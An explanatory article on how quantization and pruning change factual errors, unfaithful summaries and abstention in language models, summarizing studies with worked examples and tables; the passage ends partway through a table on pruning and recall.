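# How Quantization and Pruning Change Hallucination in Language Models, and Whether Extra Precision in Feed-Forward Layers Protects Facts

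## What quantization and pruning do to a language model, and what counts as a hallucination

Quantization and pruning shrink a language model, which is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces these numbers with less precise ones that take fewer bits, and pruning deletes some of them. Developers do this mostly to reduce the hardware a model needs. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) puts the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 350 gigabytes, so holding the model takes several graphics processors. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reduced OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to 3 bits per weight, after which it took 63 gigabytes and ran on a single graphics processor.

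The compressed model approximates the original, and some of its answers change. A model that gave the right year for a treaty may give a wrong one after compression. People call this a hallucination, though the word covers several other failures. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a model compute, attribute much of a model's factual knowledge to its feed-forward layers. One proposed remedy is therefore to compress most of the model heavily but keep more bits in the feed-forward layers that matter most, which is called mixed precision. Whether that works depends on what these layers do, how rounding and deletion affect them, and which failures one counts.

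### One transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

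Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", it can carry what earlier layers computed at "France" over to "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The feed-forward layer does no such moving and processes each position separately. In most current models, including Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral, it has three weight matrices, the gate, up and down projections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, write it as

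FFN(x) = (x W_up ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate)) W_down

where x is the vector from the stream, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth curve that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed this gated design as a replacement for an older one with two matrices.

For each neuron, the gate and up projections each compute one number from x, and the product of the two is that neuron's coefficient. The down projection holds one row of weights per neuron. The layer multiplies each row by its neuron's coefficient and adds the sum of the results to the stream. An error in the gate or up projection therefore changes the coefficient that scales a neuron's row, while an error in the down projection changes the row itself.

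The three matrices in these layers hold most of a model's parameters, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a compression scheme that leaves all of them uncompressed saves little memory. For any one token, most neurons contribute almost nothing. When Liu and colleagues skipped the 70% of neurons with the smallest coefficients, perplexity (the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. But the skipped neurons differ from token to token, so this result doesn't justify permanently removing 70% of them.

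### Rounding the weights

The simplest form of quantization allows only evenly spaced values. With N bits there are 2^N of them, and so 2^N − 1 gaps between the smallest and the largest. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, give the usual recipe for one row of weights:

- step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^N − 1)
- zero point = round(−smallest weight / step)
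- stored integer = round(weight / step + zero point), clipped to lie between 0 and 2^N − 1

To use the weight, the software subtracts the zero point from the stored integer and multiplies the result by the step. For an invented row of six weights whose range is 1.5, the table gives each weight after rounding, with the size of the error in brackets.

| Original | 4 bits (step 0.10) | 3 bits (step 0.214) | 2 bits (step 0.50) |
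|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 (0.00) | −0.86 (0.06) | −1.00 (0.20) |
| −0.33 | −0.30 (0.03) | −0.43 (0.10) | −0.50 (0.17) |
| −0.06 | −0.10 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.06) |
| 0.12 | 0.10 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.12) |
| 0.28 | 0.30 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.22) |
| 0.70 | 0.70 (0.00) | 0.64 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.20) |
| Mean error | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.162 |

At 2 bits, dividing the weight 0.28 by the scale of 0.50 gives 0.56. Adding the zero point of 2 gives 2.56, which rounds to 3, and 3 decodes to (3 − 2) × 0.50 = 0.50. The weight 0.70 also decodes to 0.50. The row still resembles the original at 4 bits, but at 2 bits the different weights within each of two pairs decode to the same value.

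Since the step depends on the largest and smallest weights in the row, one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. The usual fix is to split the row into groups, each with its own step and zero point. Splitting the row above into two groups of three reduces the mean error at 2 bits from 0.162 to 0.073, about the same as 3 bits gave without groups. However, the steps and zero points also need storage, and with groups of three they would take more room than the weights. Frantar and colleagues used larger groups. Their 2-bit models took about 2.2 bits per weight with groups of 128 and about 2.6 with groups of 32. On OPT-175B, going from groups of 128 to groups of 32 lowered perplexity from 9.58 to 8.94, compared with 8.34 at full precision. According to *RAMP* (2026), groups of 64 to 128 weights are now standard in production. Models described as "2-bit" can therefore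 use rather different amounts of memory, so a fair comparison has to include the storage for steps and zero points.

The table used round-to-nearest, which *TTQ* (2026) describes as the simplest way to keep the new weights close to the old ones. However, the weights affect the model through the layer's output, which also depends on the inputs.

GPTQ, developed by Frantar and colleagues, quantizes weights in a way that tries to preserve each layer's output. It runs calibration data (128 passages of ordinary web text in the original experiments) through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then rounds each weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to cancel as much of the new error as possible. It calculates these adjustments using information about which inputs tend to be large together. On OPT-175B at 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised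 perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, perplexity was above 7,000 with round-to-nearest and 8.68 with GPTQ.

AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest, and that weight size is a poor way to identify them. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Mixing number formats inside one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This preserves the product but reduces the rounding error by roughly that factor, provided the enlarged weights do not widen the range of values in their group.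 In the same test, this also gave a perplexity of 11.39, with every weight at 3 bits.

GPTQ and AWQ still degrade models badly at 2 bits. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) includes both as baselines on two newer models of 3 billion parameters, with small groups of 16 or 32 weights. All perplexities were between 7.3 and 8.5 at 4 bits, and between 8.2 and 11.4 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, perplexity rose to between 26 and 35 with GPTQ, and to hundreds of thousands or more with AWQ.

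All three methods round a model after it is trained. Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights during training, so the model can learn weights that still work after rounding. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) describe a loop that runs a training step in full precision, updates the weights, and then rounds them to fewer bits. They rate this method the most accurate of the standard options, so damage measured in a model rounded after training is weak evidence about a model trained for low precision. Quantization-aware training also takes the most resources, whereas Frantar and colleagues estimate that rounding after training needs only a few thousand text samples and a few hours. Methods also differ in whether they round the activations (the intermediate values that flow between layers) along with the weights. GPTQ and AWQ leave activations at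 16 bits.

### Deleting weights and layers

The oldest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero until a chosen share of the weights, called the sparsity, has been removed. Its weakness is that a small weight can still contribute a lot when its input is large, a problem AWQ also exposed in rounding. Suppose a neuron adds up two weighted inputs. The first input has a typical size of 50 and a weight of 0.2, and the second has a typical size of 1 and a weight of 0.9. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, which contributes about 10 to the sum, and keeps the second, which contributes 0.9.

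The case is hardly far-fetched, because in large language models a few features run about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a rule called Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute size times the norm of its input over the calibration data:

score of weight (i, j) = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

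Wanda compares scores only among weights that feed the same output, deletes the lowest-scoring share in each group, and leaves the rest unchanged. At 50% sparsity, the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B on seven standard tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights, did slightly better at 54.9%. The 65-billion-parameter version's accuracy barely fell under Wanda (67.0% to 66.7%), so results on small models may overstate the damage to large ones.

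Setting scattered weights in a matrix to zero does not by itself make a model faster, because ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros. Some graphics processors can run faster when at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero. This constraint lowers accuracy, which fell to 48.5% for LLaMA-7B in the same test.

A cruder approach removes whole layers (here meaning complete blocks, attention and feed-forward together), which leaves a shorter model that runs faster on any hardware. This is possible because each block only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the other terms of the sum in place, although later blocks then receive a slightly different input from the one they were trained on. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the run of blocks whose output most resembled its input, retrained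 the model briefly and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of world knowledge and problem solving. Scores stayed nearly flat until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the early Qwen models. *ShortGPT* (2024) similarly reported keeping about 90% of performance after removing about a quarter of the parameters.

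Over the flat stretch of MMLU scores, loss on ordinary text rose steadily as layers were removed, so the stable scores don't show that the model was unharmed. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible choice of layers, in groups of two, on newer models without retraining. Even the best way to remove 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. The paper also tested a repair that fits a linear map to imitate the missing layers and folds it into the down projection of the last layer before each gap. The best choice with this repair gave a perplexity of 22.2. Every model had a few groups, usually the first ones, where deleting any one group more than doubled perplexity.

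### Three failures under one name

Researchers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as a fluent response that follows the instruction but is untrue. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating hallucination from factuality, and defines it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied. For example, if a model whose training data ends in 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games who hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, the answer is false but not a hallucination under this definition, because it matches the training data. For a study of compression, it helps to avoid the term and separate three outcomes.

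A factual error is a wrong answer to a factual question that the model had to answer from its weights alone. The Tokyo answer is one, but it doesn't distort a comparison, because the full-precision model makes the same mistake and only the errors that compression adds matter. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an exact-match test marks a correct answer wrong if the answer key lacks that wording. If compression changes only how a model phrases its answers, such a test can show a loss of knowledge that didn't happen.

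Output is unfaithful if it contradicts or adds to a source document that the model was given, even if the output is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document states that Google was founded in 2001, so a model that answers 1998 is correct but unfaithful to the document. Additions are harder to classify than contradictions. Under the faithfulness criterion in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), any claim that the reference does not support is a hallucination, while the factual criterion counts only claims that are untrue or contradict the reference. A true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

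The remaining failure is answering when the model should have abstained. Bang and colleagues asked about a bookstore in Hong Kong that does not exist, and the model described its unique collections. No stored fact could have made that answer correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. These are also factual errors, but more precise weights would not correct them if the model never learned the date. The model needed a usable signal that it did not know.

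Abstention also distorts the most common measure, accuracy, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In an invented example, a full-precision model and two compressed versions of it take the same 100-question test.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 60 | 25 | 15 | 29% |
| Version A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% |
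| Version B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 44% |

Accuracy falls by ten points in both versions. Version A gives the same number of wrong answers as the original, because it abstains on ten questions that the original got right. Version B gives fifteen more wrong answers than the original. Readers cannot distinguish the two versions if a paper reports only accuracy. The last column shows that the denominator also matters, since version A's error rate is no worse than the original's per question asked but somewhat worse per answer given.

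Real models differ by as much. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference answer on 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, almost entirely because Llama abstained more often. A model can keep its count of wrong answers low by often declining to answer, and GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions on the same test.

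## How many factual errors quantization adds

At 5 bits per weight or more, a quantized model usually answers factual questions about as well as the original. At 4 bits, models with several billion parameters lose a little accuracy. The loss is clear at 3 bits, and at 2 bits some models do no better than guessing. Very small models fare worse, and an unsuitable quantization method can ruin even a large model at 8 bits.

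### One model in 55 versions

In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of the open model Qwen3.6 27B on trivia. He downloaded some from Unsloth and Bartowski and made others with the open-source program llama.cpp.

The questions come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) and are meant to test facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. A model has either stored such a fact or has to guess. Of the 1,400 questions, 557 use Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field plus one checkable detail, such as a paper. The language model GPT-5 wrote another 401, and nearly all of these are easy because a model cannot write questions beyond its own knowledge.

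Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third-smallest landmark answers it correctly and the second-smallest does not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly but a larger one missed, since such questions tend to be ambiguous. The table gives Migdał's example for each tier and the full-precision score of Qwen3.6 27B.

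| Tier | Smallest landmark that knows the answer | Example | Full-precision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | 99.5% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Second largest moon of Saturn | 97.5% |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Composer of the opera *Prince Igor* | 78.5% |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Highest mountain in Oceania | 38% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | Founding year of the Norwegian Olympic Museum | 10% |
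| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research field of Myung Hoon Sunwoo | 3% |
| 7 | None | Opening year of a bridge in El Brull, Spain | 4% |

The overall score, a plain average of the seven tiers, was 47.2% for the original model. Versions larger than 20 gigabytes, which Migdał describes as 5-bit or more, did as well as the original. The 3-bit versions scored lower, and accuracy fell more steeply among the 2-bit versions. His chart of overall accuracy runs from 35% to 50%, so even the smallest versions seem to have lost no more than about 12 points, or a quarter of the original's score.

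File size turned out to be a poorer guide to the loss than how far a version's predictions had drifted from the original's. Migdał measured the drift as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to t as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Across the quantized versions, accuracy fell almost linearly as the average divergence rose, with a correlation of −0.981. Anyone who has the original model can therefore estimate the loss of accuracy from the divergence, without writing trivia questions, although the slope might differ for another model.

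Perplexity is a cruder check because it uses only the probability of the actual next token. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), several 5-bit formats of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a perplexity of about 7.43 but differed markedly on mathematics and instruction following.

Quantizing a large model to 4 bits seems to be a better use of memory than running a smaller model at full precision. Li tested 93 open models and found that accuracy rises by about 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A 4-bit version takes roughly a quarter of the original's memory. A full-precision model of that size would have a quarter of the parameters and, on Li's trend, would score almost 10 points lower than the original. Good 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6 lost much less than that. The advantage shrinks at the lowest precisions, where quantizing further reduces accuracy faster than switching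 to a smaller model does. Migdał suggests this is because training fits a small model's weights to the data, while quantization only approximates the original model's weights or outputs, but he did not test this.

### From 4 bits to 2

The curve is steep in the same place on other tests. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

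| | Full precision | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

The 2-bit model did no better on MMLU than random guessing, which scores 25%, so it showed no knowledge. Math performance declined before factual knowledge did: at 3 bits, the model kept more than 60% of its original margin over guessing on MMLU but less than a fifth of its GSM8K score, probably because one wrong step in a calculation makes the final answer wrong.

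This 2-bit model collapsed, while Migdał's 2-bit versions kept most of their facts. Part of the reason may be that versions labelled "2-bit" use different amounts of memory. Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, tested eight models in the llama.cpp formats and found that the 2-bit versions usually kept acceptable accuracy. Their 2-bit file of Llama 3 8B takes 3.2 gigabytes, or 3.2 bits per weight, and the 70B file uses 3.0 bits per weight. These formats use more than 2 bits because they store scales and give more bits to the more sensitive weights. Migdał's versions also use llama.cpp formats, and his 20-gigabyte boundary for "5 bits" is nearer 6 bits per weight.

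Better methods also reduce the drop in accuracy, though it can still be large. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) stores weights in blocks of eight and allows only certain combinations of bits within a block. At 2 bits per weight, plus roughly 0.2 for decoding tables, four models kept 69% of their full-precision accuracy on average.

### Why small models lose more

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, quantized Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the models' MMLU scores with AWQ at 4 bits. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the loss as a share of how far above guessing each model scored before quantization.

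| Model | Full precision | 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.4% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.6% | 58.9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 66.3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3% | 81.3% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.0% | 85.7% | none |

Quantization affects the smallest model most and makes little difference above 3 billion parameters. The choice of method also matters most for the smallest model. Averaged over six tests, 4-bit AWQ lowered the 1B model's score by 5.7 points and 4-bit GPTQ lowered it by 10.1, while neither lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by as much as half a point.

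The usual explanation is that larger models have more spare parameters and so absorb the noise that rounding adds. *Towards Green AI* (2026) offers this as an intuition and does not test it, but estimates of storage capacity are consistent with it. Li cites two estimates of how much knowledge a model can hold, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. Developers tend to train small models on nearly as much text as large ones, so a small model is likely to be closer to its limit and to depend more on the exact value of each weight. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models trained on more data are harder to quantize, which is consistent with this explanation. The capacity estimates also suggest why problems start around 3 bits, since if a model holds 3 bits of knowledge per weight, no rounding method can fit all of it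 into 2.

Small models do even worse when they have to produce an exact name without a list of options. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models of five sizes for commands to install software packages for the programming language Go. They counted a package as invented if its web address did not respond. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and wait for somebody to install it.

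On one set of short programming tasks, the 0.5B model invented 53.58% of the packages it named at full precision and 98.78% at 4 bits. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, it invented 40.60% at full precision, 43.04% at 8 bits, and 96.11% at 4 bits. The 14B model's rate on the forum questions rose by only 6.6 percentage points at 4 bits.

These rates are hard to interpret alone because quantization also changed how many packages the models named. On the forum questions, the 1.5B model's rate rose from 46.17% to 62.93% at 4 bits, but it named only about a third as many packages, so the number of invented ones fell from about 9,900 to about 4,750. The 7B model's rate fell from 34.00% to 10.21%, the only large improvement in the study, while the number of packages it named fell from 4,185 to 1,655. That improvement did not carry over to prompts based on a catalogue of Go packages,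 where the same model's rate rose from 50.76% at 8 bits to 60.11% at 4 bits. Haque and colleagues also acknowledge that some packages can be installed even though their address does not respond, so the absolute rates may be too high, but that can hardly explain a jump from 54% to 99%.

### Which facts go first

Migdał concludes from his chart of the seven tiers that the model lost the most obscure facts first. Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They rounded Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to 3 bits with two different methods and tested it on the 14,000 questions in PopQA, which they sorted into eight groups by the popularity of each question's subject. Accuracy fell least for the least popular and the most popular subjects, and by more than 10 points in the groups between them. Other models also tended to lose less on unpopular subjects.

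The two findings are compatible because a score can't fall by more than its starting value. Qwen3.6 scored 3% on tier 6 at full precision, so it can lose at most 3 points there. The next table combines the real starting scores with hypothetical loss rates, in which rounding destroys a larger share of the known facts in each harder tier. It leaves out tier 7, where Li attributes part of the scores to lucky guesses.

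| Tier | Full-precision score | Share of correct answers lost (invented) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 15% | 11.8 |
| 4 | 38% | 30% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3% | 60% | 1.8 |

The relative loss grows at every step, but the loss in points peaks in the middle. Chang and colleagues measured the loss in points and report the same peak. If their model knew little about unpopular subjects before quantization, it could have lost a large share of that knowledge and still shown only a small drop in points. One could test this by taking only the questions the original model answered correctly and counting how many the 3-bit model gets wrong in each popularity group.

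The two tests also measure obscurity differently. PopQA ranks questions by how popular their subject is, while Li's tiers rank them by how large a model has to be to answer correctly. These rankings can disagree, because a popular subject can have little-known attributes. Tier 4 consists of questions that Qwen3 32B got wrong, and Qwen3.6 27B is a model of similar size from the same family. The tier 4 facts that Qwen3.6 27B does get right are therefore probably near the limit of what it can store, and should be expected to be easily lost.

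Another result from Chang and colleagues fits this arithmetic less neatly. They measured how much 3-bit rounding raised Llama-3-70B's average loss per token, which has no upper limit, on 10,000 web documents. Documents that the model already predicted badly, with a loss of 4 or more, got worse by only 0.14 with AWQ and 0.30 with GPTQ. Many documents that it had predicted well, with a loss of 1 or less, got worse by an average of 0.67 with AWQ and 1.00 with GPTQ. A similar effect may explain this, since a loss of 4 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 2%, which leaves little skill to destroy. But this is weak evidence about knowledge, because text can be hard to predict without containing rare facts.

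The difference between absolute and relative loss probably explains most of the conflict. If so, most of the new errors will concern moderately well-known subjects, because the original model was already wrong about most obscure ones. The few obscure facts it did know are the most likely to be lost.

### The same average with different answers

Accuracy is a net figure. If a compressed model gets ten questions wrong that the original got right, and ten right that the original got wrong, its accuracy does not move. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, therefore propose a measure called Correctness Agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If their accuracies are a and b, the agreement must satisfy

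max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ agreement ≤ min(a, b)

If a model scores 60% both before and after compression, the two versions can both be correct on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. The compressed model may therefore have lost anywhere from none to two thirds of the original's correct answers.

For example, they tested Mistral-7B in llama.cpp's 2-bit format on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Their accuracy and agreement figures imply the following split.

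| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 42.3% | 3.4% |
| Original wrong | 4.1% | 50.2% |

Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.4%, even though 7.5% of the questions changed between right and wrong.

It is unclear how much of this is due to rounding. The 8-bit version of the same model differed from the original on 6.3% of the questions, nearly as many as the 2-bit version. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other three between full precision and 8 bits, by about 10 to 17 points. Rounding to 8 bits rarely changes accuracy that much. Rababah and colleagues may have scored the original and compressed models with different software, which would explain some of the disagreement.

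Two of their interpretations also go too far. They equate an agreement of 68.2% with a "flip rate" of 31.8%, but that 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. Their example of equal accuracy is a model that scored 52% on a test with two options per question. Two models guessing at random on that test would agree about as rarely. The argument about averages is sound, but these experiments do not reliably measure the size of the effect.

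The problem is smaller for open-ended questions such as Li's, because a damaged model rarely guesses the right composer or founding year, whereas it often picks the right option from a list by luck. The net drop in accuracy on open-ended questions is therefore close to the number of facts lost.

A real drop in scores can also be small enough to look like noise. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantization never lowered any of five models' scores by more than 3.1 points on four reasoning tests, and that the confidence intervals before and after always overlapped. But for the two Llama models and Mistral-7B, all twelve scores were 0.6 to 2.4 points lower in the 4-bit format than at full precision. If quantization had no effect, about half of them should have risen.

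### Correct answers lost and false answers added

When a model no longer answers a question correctly, most of these tests cannot show whether it gave a false answer or abstained. Li's grading separates abstentions from wrong answers but scores both as zero. So the fall Migdał measured counts lost correct answers, and the number of new false answers could be smaller.

An older study, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), counted false statements directly. It tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat on questions from five domains. GPT-4 split each response into factual statements and judged whether each was true. On a sample of ChatGPT's responses, GPT-4's judgements matched human annotators' 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the domain. The table gives the share of responses with at least one false statement, averaged here over the five domains.

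| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 67.3% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 65.6% | 67.8% | 68.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that 8-bit quantization mostly has a minimal effect and that 4-bit quantization adds significantly more hallucination. Their figures support this only weakly, since most of the increase in both models had already appeared at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the hallucination rate for both models rose by about 7 points in biomedicine but fell by 1 to 2 points in finance. The starting rates were high partly because the study kept questions on which ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts. Both models date from 2023, so the study is more useful for showing how to count false statements than for estimating what current models lose to quantization.

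The studies treat an abstention in different ways, and their results are not interchangeable.

| Source | What it counts | How an abstention counts |
|---|---|---|
| Migdał, with questions from Li | Correct answers | As a wrong answer |
| Chang and colleagues, on PopQA | Exact matches with the answer key | As a wrong answer |
| Rababah and colleagues | Correct choices from a list | The model cannot abstain |
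| Haque and colleagues | Invented packages per package named | Left out of the rate |
| Li and colleagues | Responses with a false statement | As a response without hallucination |

Only the last two measures would detect that a model had become more cautious as it lost knowledge. The rate of invented packages could fall if the model stopped naming packages it was unsure of, which may partly explain the 7B model's result on Stack Overflow questions.

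### Answers from a supplied document

Quantization might do less harm when the model can read the answer in a document the user supplies instead of recalling it, and a test on Finnish patient records largely supports this. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), going from full precision to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 95.3% to 92.1% and that of Qwen3-30B from 95.1% to 94.1%. But Llama's share of wrong answers rose by two thirds, from 4.7% to 7.9%, which matters if a doctor relies on the answers.

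The number of bits predicts the damage only when the quantization method suits the model. In the same test, Llama-3.1-70B fell to 65.1% with the 8-bit scheme, and a related model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. Eight bits can store more than four, so the fault must lie in the scheme or in how the software applied it. Similarly, Lee, Park and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B lost 10.7 points on MMLU with an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, but lost nothing with AWQ at 4 bits.

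Accuracy on patient records measures only part of faithfulness, because a correct answer can also include unsupported claims. *Faithfulness Is Not Free* (2026) tests for such claims after rounding the key-value cache to fewer bits. This cache stores intermediate results for each token a model reads, so that attention can use them later. The paper checks the answers with two automatic classifiers and a language model acting as judge. On one set of questions, all three checks showed a drop in faithfulness, but the two classifiers' scores correlated at only 0.44, so a study that relies on one of them could easily miss the harm. On another set, with few retrieved documents, only the judge showed a drop, and it agreed with human raters just 76% of the time there. The paper kept the weights at full precision, so its results don't show how rounding them would affect a summary.

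## How pruning changes factual errors and unfaithful summaries

Pruning can make a model worse at recalling facts and better at sticking to a document, probably because it removes associations stored in the weights. A model needs these associations to answer from memory, so losing them causes factual errors. It needs few of them to summarize a document, where they can introduce details that contradict the text. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that summarized a news story about the "Bolton-born boxer Amir Khan" and said he was born in Boston.

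### Summaries by pruned models

Chrysostomou and colleagues used SparseGPT and Wanda to prune Mistral 7B, OPT-IML 30B and three sizes of Llama-2 to 50% sparsity. They then had the models summarize news articles, legal contracts and abstracts of medical trials. The study excluded magnitude pruning and two other models because their perplexity rose too far, so the results apply only to models that still write fluently.

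Three automatic metrics compared each summary with its source. Two are versions of SummaC, which relies on a model that estimates whether one sentence supports another. The simpler version is

score = (1/K) × Σₖ maxₙ e(n, k)

where K is the number of sentences in the summary and e(n, k) is how strongly sentence n of the document supports sentence k of the summary. The remaining metric, HaRiM+, compares how probable the summary's words are with and without the document. In 284 of 300 comparisons, the pruned model had a significantly lower hallucination risk than the original. It did worse in only one, by 1%.

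SummaC favours copying, because a sentence copied from the document has full support even if it doesn't belong in a summary, so the human ratings are more informative. Two people compared summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model wrote which, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated Llama-2 7B, which had gained most on the automatic metrics, and Mistral 7B, which had gained least. The table shows the number of articles for which raters picked each version.

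| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more unsupported content? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| omits more important information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| is closer in meaning to the source? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

If pruning made no difference to Llama-2 7B, a split as uneven as 31 to 14 would occur less than 2% of the time. Mistral's 12 to 10 split is no evidence of a change. The pruned Llama also left out important information more often, and a summary that contains less has fewer chances to be wrong. For both models, raters more often judged the unpruned version's summary closer in meaning to the source, so fewer hallucinations did not make the summaries better overall.

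Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces a model to rely on the document. They show that summaries shared more words and phrases with the source at 50% sparsity, and that hallucination risk was lower where this overlap was higher. But overlap and risk both change with sparsity, so they could move together without one causing the other. The explanation also fits only part of the Llama-2 results, where overlap fell until about 30% sparsity and then rose, while hallucination risk fell throughout. Copying may explain the improvement after 30%, but for Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda, more than a third of the improvement on one metric came before that point.

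### Recall fails before reading does

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, then tested the pruned models on questions with and without a supporting text. In one test, the text contained a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, and the model had to give the made-up answer. The table shows how far they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

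| Test | Where the model can find the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Weights | 30% |
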